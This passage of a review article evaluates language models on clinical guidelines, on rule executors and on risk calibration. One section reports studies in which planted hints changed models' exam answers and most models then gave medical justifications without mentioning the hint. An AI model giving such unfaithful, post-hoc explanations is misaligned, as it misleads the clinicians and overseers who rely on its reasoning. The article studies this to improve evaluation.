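| Bone tenderness | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Able to take four steps | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A method called dynamic time warping lines up the two lists at the lowest total distance. It has to pair the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, and it cannot go backwards or leave a step out. One step may be paired with several, however, so bone tenderness has to share one of the model's two steps. Sharing the second costs 0.7 and sharing the first costs 0.8, so the method chooses the second. The cost is the average distance over the resulting pairs:

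cost = (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.33

Most of that comes from the step the model skipped. If the bone is not tender, the decision against an X-ray is still correct, and a test that graded only the answer would miss the omission. But the next patient with the same pain and ability to walk might have a tender bone and a fracture.

### Good paths to wrong answers, and the reverse

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models. The table shows five of them, with costs as percentages. Lower costs and higher accuracies are better.

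| Model | Cost, full case given | Accuracy, full case given | Cost, model must ask | Accuracy, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 42.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.4 followed the reference pathways most closely but reached the right decision less often than Qwen3-235B, which deviated from them much more. Across all 16 models, deviation from the pathways correlates only weakly (−0.24) with accuracy when the model is given the full case.

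This is partly because the cost is an average. A typical pathway has six steps. If a model closely matches the first five, at a distance of 0.1 each, but gets the last one wrong, at a distance of 0.9, its cost is (0.5 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.23. That is better than GPT-5.4's average, but the patient may still get the wrong treatment.

Even when given the guideline, the models made the wrong decision in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of cases. The models Epstein tested did much better once they had the rule, but they were given a single clause, while these models had to follow several steps of a whole guideline. Small errors add up over several steps. If a model gets each of six steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

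Accuracy fell much further, by an average of 40.5 percentage points, when the models had to ask for the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 75.4% to 45.4%. Some models also failed to complete the dialogue in the required format. GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of its dialogues, but even if all the incomplete ones were counted as wrong, it was right in at most 32% of those it completed. Claude completed 99.2%, so formatting can't explain its drop. Hager and colleagues had found a smaller drop, of 11 to 13 points, when their models had to request the information themselves.

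Baichuan-M3, a version of Qwen3-235B with further training in clinical decision-making, was more accurate than Qwen3-235B when it had to ask questions but less accurate when it had the full case. Its path cost was worse in both settings.

### Several acceptable routes

A high cost means that a model departed from the reference pathway, which is not always a fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pathways do not cover every possible clinical workflow. Doctors can often collect the same facts in a different order, but a model that does so receives a higher cost.

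Under the ankle rule, the doctor can check the outer malleolus, the inner malleolus and the patient's ability to walk in any order, because any one positive item leads to an X-ray. Suppose the reference lists them in that order and a model checks all three in reverse. If matching steps have a distance of 0.1 and all others 0.9, the best alignment has an average distance of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63. The model has done everything the rule requires, but its average distance is nearly twice that of the model that never considered bone tenderness.

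This is likely in practice, because when a guideline lists several criteria that must all hold, Chen and colleagues instruct GPT-5.2 to turn them into successive steps. The order of those steps can then come from the conversion rather than the guideline, and the tested model cannot determine that order. Some of the 27-point rise in the average penalty in the multi-turn version may therefore reflect a different but sensible order of questions.

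Chen and colleagues also calculated the cost with another method, which penalizes out-of-order steps less. GPT-5.4 still had the lowest cost with the full case, and the costs from the two methods correlated at 0.88. The choice of method therefore seems to affect the size of the costs more than it affects which models do well.

### Model-written cases and model judges

Both benchmarks use synthetic patients. In MEGA-CDP, each case contains the facts that its pathway needs and leads to one correct decision, and the instructions for writing cases forbid extra information. Real notes omit relevant facts and include many irrelevant ones. When the model is given the full case, the test is probably easier than clinical work, which makes the models' errors more worrying. A review of material from 500 guidelines checked whether each case fitted its pathway and found problems in fewer than 1% of cases,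 but it did not check whether the cases resembled real patients.

Two annotators chose which path was closer to the reference in each of 200 pairs. Their choices matched the cost measure's ranking 90% of the time, and they agreed with each other equally often. This supports using the cost to measure similarity to the reference, but the annotators were not asked whether the more distant path was medically acceptable.

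Another concern is that OpenAI models wrote the references and judged the answers, and an OpenAI model had the best path cost. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4 also came first when Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was the judge. The references could still favor GPT-5.4, which may break a guideline into steps much as its predecessor GPT-5.2 did in the references. Every judge would then find a closer match. References written by doctors or by another company's model would settle this.

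Neither benchmark reports how doctors would score on the same cases. Hospital care in Bao and colleagues' comparison also fell short of the guidelines, so a perfect score may be the wrong standard for a model, at least where the guideline leaves room for judgement.

### Whether written steps show how the model reached its answer

In the single-turn version of MEGA-CDP, the path consists of the steps the model writes down. A model could decide from a general impression of the case and then write steps that fit the guideline. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), graders have to assess faithfulness separately, because reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

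The clearest evidence that models' medical explanations can be unfaithful comes from planted hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, with a line added that named a wrong option as the correct one. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Without hints, they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint changed most of those answers. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. The other two almost never mentioned it, and instead gave medical reasons for answers that the hint had produced.

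Other experiments remove a piece of evidence that the model cited and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question behind each reasoning step, one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. They take the lower rate for correct answers (21.2%, compared with 39.8% for incorrect ones) as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

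A less worrying explanation is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. If a patient has two tender malleoli, a doctor will order an X-ray even when told about only one. Easy questions have more spare clues, and models also answer them correctly more often, which would produce the pattern that Bolla and colleagues found. Some of the changes in answers may also be noise, because the models sometimes gave different answers to an identical question.

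In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from a model's written reasoning, cut it short or swapped a decisive word, then had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. They also changed details in the questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" in one about mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

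Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Most of the models they tested are small or old, and all the questions are multiple choice. A model that has memorized which drug prevents mountain sickness does not need written steps, and the median open-weight model did no better with them than without.

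Tasks that require calculation are different. Reasoning step by step nearly doubled GPT-4's score on MedCalc-Bench, so the written steps did contribute there. A guideline pathway with six conditions probably lies somewhere between a calculation and a remembered fact. Chen and colleagues' results hint that on these pathways, too, written steps can differ in quality while decisions are equally accurate. Two versions of Qwen3-30B both had an accuracy of 63.0%, but the path cost was 50.2% for the version that reasons at length before it answers and 34.3% for the other. Perhaps the reasoning version worked through some steps in its preliminary reasoning and left them out of its final list.

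### Evidence from questions and changed cases

The questions a model asks are better evidence of whether it followed a guideline's steps than what it says afterwards. In the multi-turn version of MEGA-CDP, a model that never asks about bone tenderness, and is never told about it, cannot have used that finding. Asking about it doesn't prove that the model used it, however, because the model may ignore the reply.

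MEGA-CDP's trees would also make it easy to test models by changing one deciding fact at a time. Each yes-or-no question has two branches, so a tester could write two cases that differ only in the answer to the last question and lead to different decisions. A model that relies on the overall similarity of cases will tend to give the same decision for both, even if its written steps closely match the reference. Extra clues in the cases would not confuse this test, because the changed fact determines the correct decision under the guideline.

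Bao and colleagues ran a related test on hospital records with their own system, Decision2Care. At each step, a model gives a probability for every option, without writing an explanation, and ordinary code acts on the result. This let the team remove one source of evidence and repeat the diagnosis. Among 37 pancreatitis patients with results for lipase and amylase, the two pancreatic enzymes, leaving those results out lowered accuracy by 54.1 points. Removing any other source made no difference. For these patients, the system's answers therefore depended on laboratory tests, the kind of evidence on which the pancreatitis guideline bases the diagnosis.

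## Model against program: the same guideline and the same patient data

Testers can separate errors in execution from errors in extraction by giving a model and a rule executor the same guideline and patient data and comparing their decisions. The closest thing to such a test is a lung-cancer experiment from October 2026, which *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports as part of the work on MedDEx, a system that plans treatment.

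### How MedDEx divides the work

MedDEx uses a language model to read and write, and code to apply the guideline:

1. **Reading.** The model turns the record into a fixed set of values, such as the type of tumour, any earlier treatment, and whether there is a driver mutation (one that fuels the cancer's growth and that a drug may be able to target).
2. **Applying the guideline.** Code computes the cancer's stage and selects one of nine treatment scenarios.
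3. **Writing.** The model receives the record, the values and the guideline text for the selected scenario, and writes the plan.

The stage has three parts. T describes the size and local growth of the tumour, N describes the lymph nodes it has reached, and M records whether it has spread to distant sites (M1) or not (M0). The code checks the conditions below from top to bottom and stops at the first one that is true.

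| | Condition | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, driver mutation, cancer has progressed after treatment | Advanced with mutation, later treatment |
| 2 | M1, driver mutation | Advanced with mutation, first treatment |
| 3 | M1, at most five distant tumours, no earlier treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | M1, cancer has progressed after treatment | Advanced without mutation, later treatment |
| 5 | M1 | Advanced without mutation, first treatment |
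| 6 | M0, surgery complete | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | M0, N3 | Locally advanced, inoperable |
| 8 | M0, and N2, T3 or T4 | Possibly operable |
| 9 | M0 | Operable |

The order of the conditions is part of the rule. A patient with distant spread and a driver mutation whose cancer has progressed after treatment meets conditions 1, 2, 4 and 5, and condition 1 determines the answer only because it comes first.

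Lu and colleagues follow one patient through the system. Surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two lymph nodes contained cancer. The code computed stage T1bN1M0 and selected post-surgical treatment. The model then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR mutations. This matched the clinician's plan. Another system, LCAgent, recommended the same drug but overlooked the affected lymph node.

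### The matched comparison

In the main test, Lu and colleagues gave a model the same patient values that the executor received, plus the correct stage, and asked it to choose the scenario. The model was probably Qwen2.5-7B, which they used in the neighbouring analyses. The patients come from LungCURE, a benchmark of 1,000 lung-cancer cases from *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

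The table shows how often the choice matched a reference scenario. Each model row adds to the prompt or method in the row above.

| Who chose the scenario | All patients | No distant spread | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| + the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
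| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| + a vote over five answers | 36.1% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The 38.3% does not fairly measure execution, because the model had no rules to execute. With the entry rules, it was still 20.4 points behind the executor. Almost all of that gap comes from patients with distant spread, for whom the difference was 37.7 points, compared with 4.3 points for the others. Overlapping conditions may partly explain this, since a model that ignores their order can easily pick a later one that also fits.

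Step-by-step reasoning didn't improve exact agreement, but it raised the model's score from 75.2% to 94.2% on a looser measure that requires only the right group of scenarios. The executor also scored 94.2% on that measure, so the model's remaining disadvantage was in choosing between related scenarios.

The worked examples hurt performance even though the executor had supplied their answers. Lu and colleagues tested voting only together with those examples, so their results don't show whether voting alone would help. Examples can hurt larger models' performance too. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, combined reasoning, three similar worked cases and voting. GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing treatments fell from 71.0% to 50.2%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in choosing diagnostic tests rose from 46.5% to 71.5%.

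### What the reference scenarios measure

The executor scored 79.9%. It never misapplies its own rules, so the remaining 20.1% must come from wrong patient values, rules that differ from the guideline, or errors in the reference. Lu and colleagues created the reference by using a keyword program to extract the scenario from clinicians' plans, and no independent experts checked the result.

The two papers also describe those plans differently. Lu and colleagues say the plans are the ones the treating clinician actually wrote. According to Hao and colleagues, senior clinicians prepared them from structured data, strictly following the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) and the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology. If Hao and colleagues are right, the plans are a better reference for testing guideline adherence, but they also favour the executor, because its rules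 come from the same guidelines.

Comparing the model's choices directly with the executor's would avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the two differed, but their results imply a minimum. With the entry rules, the model must have differed from the executor for at least 20.4% of all patients and 37.7% of those with distant spread. Otherwise, their rates of agreement with the same reference could not be so far apart.

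*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used programs as the answer key. It converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 Python functions and tested models on 300 cases from guidelines kept out of training. Qwen3.5-9B gave the same action as the program in 58.7% of cases. When a changed fact altered the correct action, the model was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the change made no difference. Training on the functions' outputs raised its overall score to 68.3%. Some of the errors may have occurred because the model had not learned the guideline, rather than because it misapplied it.

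A wrong scenario also affected the final plan less than the table might suggest. When Lu and colleagues let the model choose the scenario within the full system, the plan's agreement with the clinician's fell by only 4.7 points, from 65.5 to 60.8 out of 100. Neighbouring scenarios may share drugs, and the model still has the patient's record when it writes the plan. Supplying the text for all nine scenarios instead of the selected one lowered agreement by 15.7 points, so much of the benefit of selecting a scenario seems to come from giving a small model less text.

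Results on two other benchmarks were mixed. On MEGA-CDP, MedDEx raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the correct conclusion from 83.2 to 96.3 out of 100. The executor ran the same trees that had produced the cases, which is ideal for code. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test, the score rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%. There the guideline often leaves several options open after the code has run, and the model has to choose among them.

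### When the executor gets poor data

The 79.9% depends on the correct stage, which a hospital system would have to work out from the record. When MedDEx did this itself, the executor's agreement was 67.0%. Lu and colleagues then removed the parts that prepare its inputs, one after another, and left the routing rules unchanged:

- Without the stage calculator, so that the model had to state the stage itself, agreement was 65.3%.
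- Without the separate request for staging information, it was 54.5%.
- With a free-text description of the patient instead of fixed values, it was 24.7%.

The executor scored 24.7%, which was worse than the model had done with good data and a bare list of scenarios. Wrong facts may not explain the whole drop, because code that expects named values may also miss a correct fact written in prose. The code can't fix either extraction problem.

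Some extraction errors don't change the final plan, because the rules depend on only a few distinctions. For example, mistaking a 1.8 cm tumour for a 2.5 cm one changes T1b to T1c, but the scenario stays the same. Qwen2.5-7B got all three parts of the stage right for 26.9% of patients with the calculator and 8.1% without it, yet removing the calculator lowered the final plan's agreement by only 1.3 points.

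A missing value can matter more. Under the rules in the first table, a patient with distant spread whose tumour nobody has tested for mutations can fall through to condition 5, which is meant for patients without a mutation. The patient record given to the model that writes the plan may show that the result is missing, but the guideline text it receives is for the wrong group or assumes a result nobody has. NEXUS code that treats an unexamined neck as not tender has the same fault. Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx with its defaults for missing values and did not test a version that abstains.

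The code can also be wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote MedDEx's rules, and Lu and colleagues checked them against the guidelines, but without independent clinical validation. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) suggests that such checks should look for omissions. When a language model turned guidelines from NICE, England's health guidance body, into rules, its most common error was to leave a key component out of an otherwise plausible rule.

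The same division of work has done well on real records when extraction was good. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) used a 14-billion-parameter model to read colonoscopy and laboratory reports, and code to decide when each patient needed another colonoscopy. The recommendation was correct for 96 of 100 patients at one English hospital trust and 93 of 100 at another. The paper cites a different study in which GPT-4o made such decisions directly and was right 94.6% of the time, but the guidelines and patients differed, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

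A gastroenterologist reviewed the full records of a further 127 patients and found that 32 belonged on another pathway, for example because of inflammatory bowel disease. The system received only the reports from one procedure and still produced recommendations for these 32. Code can check eligibility only if its input includes the facts that would exclude the patient.

### Walking a model through a decision tree

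*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a program and GPT-4o. The program stores the guideline as a decision tree and asks GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a severe one that peaks within seconds). Each answer determines the next question. Where the guideline requires two of three features, GPT-4o judges each feature and the program counts them. GPT-4o still has to interpret the note at every step, but it doesn't have to keep track of its place in the guideline.

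Deng and colleagues tested this five times on each of 323 model-written notes. In the table, precision is the share of the system's referrals that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary referrals it made. The pathway score is an F1 score, averaged so that rare pathways count as much as common ones.

| Guideline | Notes | Referral precision | Referral recall | Exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
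| Headache | 128 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Low back pain | 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The system's perfect recall is weak evidence of safety. Of the 323 notes, 288 called for referral, including every note on back pain, so always answering "refer" would also give perfect recall. Among the headache notes, 30 did not call for referral, and a precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of them.

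Many of these errors came from negative findings. GPT-4o often leaned toward referral when a note contained a phrase such as "denies neurological deficits". Questions about emergencies come first in the trees, so one mistaken "yes" can end the questions early and send the patient to hospital. The system usually stopped sooner than the correct path required. For back pain, GPT-4o had trouble with timing, such as telling a first episode from pain that had not improved for several weeks. Prostate cancer was easier because many of its questions depend on a laboratory value.

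These are mostly errors in reading the note, since the program did the counting and branching. CPGPrompt's results therefore support the MedDEx finding that code can't make up for wrong inputs. Deng and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with the plain guideline text, so their results don't show whether the tree improved its decisions.

### Would a frontier model close the gap?

The models that MedDEx used for patients all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. The matched comparison therefore compared a small model that read the rules afresh for each patient with code that two of the strongest models had written in advance and people had reviewed. A larger model would probably do better. In *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines*, the best F1 score for choosing drugs according to NICE guidelines rose from 32.1% for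 GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.0% for o1-preview, about two years later.

Nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison on a frontier model. The available experiments each lack some part of it:

- Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the guideline, but had no program working from the same extracted facts.
- Heston and Hwang compared Claude Opus 4.8 with the exact Geneva score on identical findings, but did not put the score's rules in the prompt.
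- Hao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with and without LCAgent, which selects the scenario by rule. In the version with image input, the precision of its treatment plans rose from 33% to 56% in Chinese and from 24% to 46% in English, although another measure of agreement fell in English. LCAgent also changed how the model extracted facts and which guideline text it saw, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown.

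Evidence from outside medicine suggests that the gap between model and program can be small. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions ("required unless B, unless C"). Their company sells a rule engine, so it has an interest in the outcome. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented spacecraft law. It got the other seven wrong in all 70 repeat attempts. By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. On 20 harder insurance cases, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score, while three other model configurations all got the same case wrong.

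*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, a frontier model, a database's rules as code, along with the data, and asked it to judge whether each of 100 database states was legal. GPT-5.5 recognised none of the 50 legal states, even at high reasoning effort, while checks compiled from the same rules classified all 100 states correctly. Auditing a database involves far more conditions than choosing one of nine scenarios, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would do on the lung-cancer rules.

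*CancerGUIDE* (2025) provides a better reference for a medical test. It contains the records of 121 lung-cancer patients, for whom oncologists marked the correct path through the NCCN guideline. Testers could extract the values from these records once, then give the same values and ordered rules to a frontier model and a program. They could compare both results with the oncologists' paths and with each other.

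## Whether a model's stated risks match what happens to patients

A model can state a patient's risk, such as a 10% chance of a heart attack. Unlike a published score's percentages, those that a model generates without such a score don't come from counts of real patients. Checking their calibration means comparing many of them with what later happened to the patients. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use clinical language models to predict risk focus on how well the models rank patients and pay little attention to calibration.

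When doctors act at a risk threshold, a model needs to state accurate risks as well as rank patients correctly. Suppose a hospital sends chest-pain patients home if their risk of a serious event is below 2%, roughly the rate in the HEART score's low-risk group. A model that halves every patient's true risk still ranks them correctly, but it gives 1.5% to a patient whose risk is 3%, so the hospital sends that patient home. The ranking is also correct if the model multiplies every risk by five, but the hospital then keeps a patient whose risk is 0.5% because the model gives 2.5%.

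### Stated probabilities, next-word probabilities and patients' risks

Discussions of a model's "probability" can refer to any of these:

- A stated probability is what the model writes when someone asks for a risk, such as "15%" or "unlikely".
- A next-word probability comes from the way the model produces text. At each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and researchers can read these values from many models.
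- A patient's risk is the share of similar patients who have the outcome.

To get a risk score from next-word probabilities, researchers usually ask a question with two permitted answers and compare the values for those answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) scores the risk of death within 90 days by dividing the probability the model assigns to "yes" by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no". If the model assigns 0.30 to "yes", 0.50 to "no" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The formula doesn't take into account how many patients actually die, so the score is a risk only if it happens to match the observed frequency of death.

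Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, show how easily a model's stated risks can fail to match patients' outcomes. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When the model answered at once, the probability it gave its chosen answer ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned in writing first about the same patients, that probability never fell below 99.98%. In 71.7% of cases, the written explanation ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which made the answer that followed almost certain.

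Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. A model that rounds its stated risks to the nearest 5% can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% one. Jang and colleagues based their risk scores on next-word probabilities because these were finer-grained than the numbers the model wrote out.

Describing risk in words is even less precise. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the values experts attach to them, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. The lowest risk in the experiment was about 5%, so it didn't test risks near a 2% threshold. Models may also misread such phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models take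 them to mean higher probabilities than people do.

### The 2025 test on hospital records

The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result is known. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether a language model can estimate it. They used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre, which physicians had reviewed to establish who had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B.

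The researchers got a next-word probability by asking whether the patient had the disease and offering the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No". They got a stated probability by asking how likely the disease was. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the original table of values and tested it on patients left out of the training.

Neither kind of probability ranked patients better than guessing. The average AUROC was 0.50 for next-word probabilities and 0.51 for stated ones. The next table shows the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group patients with similar predictions, measure the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps. An error of 0.10 means the average gap was 10 percentage points.

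| Source of the probability | Sepsis (43% had it) | Irregular heartbeat (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, next word | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama, next word | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, stated | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama, stated | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The next-word probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, regardless of the patient or the disease named in the question. Their calibration error is therefore roughly the difference between 33% and the share of patients with the disease, which is small for sepsis and large for heart failure. Their lower calibration error than XGBoost's on sepsis is a coincidence, and it is of little use because every patient gets nearly the same probability.

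The stated probabilities also changed for no medical reason. When Gao and colleagues added each patient's sex to the description, Llama's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01, although the patients and their diagnoses were the same.

The models' internal values contained more information than their answers did. XGBoost trained on those values ranked sepsis patients almost as well as XGBoost trained on the table.

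Both language models are now old, and newer ones rank patients far better. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model trained to return probabilities directly. The model's next-word probabilities predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926. Some of this performance may come from extra training on notes from the same hospital database, but Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built from, reached 0.899.

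Models' stated risks can still be far too high. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on one hospital's records predicted an average one-year diabetes risk of 21.3%, when the true figure was about 6.0%. The 2025 paper's claim that next-word probability is not pre-test probability still holds.

MedJev was well calibrated on medical exam questions, with calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.06 on three of the four sets. An exam question always has one correct option, so a model only has to estimate how often its own answers are right. Predicting a patient's risk of death also requires the hospital's death rate, which a single patient's record doesn't show. Good calibration on exams is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated risks will match what happens to patients.

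### Predicting strokes after a brain haemorrhage

The most detailed comparison with doctors concerns people who have bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Some of them develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, usually between 3 and 14 days after the bleed, in which part of the brain gets too little blood. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking's predictions of this complication with those of two intensive-care specialists at a Turkish hospital. Three other doctors, who did not see the predictions, decided which patients had developed it. The main analysis included 60 patients who had and 141 who had not, and left out 15 unclear cases.

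GPT-5.5 and the specialists assessed every patient three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. Each time, the model gave a risk category (low, moderate or high), a percentage risk and its confidence in that estimate. The specialists also gave a category, but they chose one of four probability ranges instead of giving a percentage.

| Measure | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
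|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-5.5 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| AUROC, specialist 1 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| AUROC, specialist 2 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| Calibration intercept, GPT-5.5 | −0.037 | −0.240 | −0.348 |
| Calibration slope, GPT-5.5 | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.969 |
| Brier score, GPT-5.5 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| False reassurance, GPT-5.5 | 7 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False reassurance, specialist 1 | 9 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
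| False reassurance, specialist 2 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

GPT-5.5's stated risks were much closer to patients' actual outcomes than those in the 2025 study. The intercept was almost ideal on day 1. By day 5 the model was overestimating risk somewhat, and its intercept of −0.348 means that patients given a 50% risk had an actual risk of about 41%. The slopes look good, but they are imprecise because there were only 60 events. The confidence interval for day 1 runs from 0.44 to 1.18, and a slope at the low end would mean the predictions were far too extreme. The complication also affected 30% of this group, and a common outcome is easier to estimate roughly than one that affects 2% of patients.

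The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Predicting the average risk of 30% for every patient would score 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and GPT-5.5's scores were only 10% to 13% better than that.

**False reassurance** means calling a patient low risk who then develops the complication. GPT-5.5 did this least often, mainly because it called patients low risk less often, in 21.8% of all assessments compared with about 40% for the specialists. Among patients who stayed free of the complication, it called 30.5% low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. The model therefore missed fewer patients in exchange for more needless scans and monitoring. This reflects a stricter threshold for calling patients low risk rather than better prediction, though it may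 be a good trade when the complication is serious and treatable.

Some of the improvement by day 5 is also misleading. Sixteen of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication by then, so the model could partly detect a complication that had already begun. When Ay and colleagues excluded these patients, the AUROC was 0.706 with one day of data and 0.710 with all three. Their inclusion probably also explains part of the fall in the number of false reassurances.

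GPT-5.5's stated confidence was of little use because it barely distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. It averaged about 74% when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong, which is roughly what a confidence of 75% should mean, although Ay and colleagues treat it as a warning.

The researchers concluded that GPT-5.5 was "non-inferior" to the specialists, meaning that its AUROC was not 0.10 or more below theirs. This margin is generous, since the specialists' AUROCs were only 0.21 to 0.26 above guessing. When the researchers sorted the model's percentages into the same four ranges the specialists used, they could no longer show non-inferiority on day 1. SEBES, a published score that grades brain swelling on the first scan, did about as well as GPT-5.5, with an AUROC of 0.716 that the model never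 clearly beat.

### Models trained on local patients

A hospital with enough records can train its own prediction model, which learns how often an outcome occurs there and what predicts it. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on predicting which patients would leave hospital within 24 hours and which emergency patients would need intensive care.

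| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| Locally trained model | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-3.5's Brier score for intensive care looks excellent, but its ranking of patients by risk was close to guessing. This can happen when an outcome is rare. If 5% of patients need intensive care, a program that gives everyone a risk of 0% has a Brier score of 0.05 but identifies none of those patients. Researchers therefore need to report ranking and calibration together.

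The discharge test favoured the local model. Many of the test's inputs came from logs of how staff used the electronic record, and Brown and colleagues chose them because they were important to a model of the same type as the local one. A language model is unlikely to have learned what such log entries imply about discharge.

Newer language models have closed some of the gap. MedJev was at least as good at predicting deaths in hospital (AUROC 0.926) as an XGBoost model trained on up to 1,000 local patients (0.902). XGBoost was still better at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit (0.809 compared with 0.745), perhaps because admission depends more on local practice.

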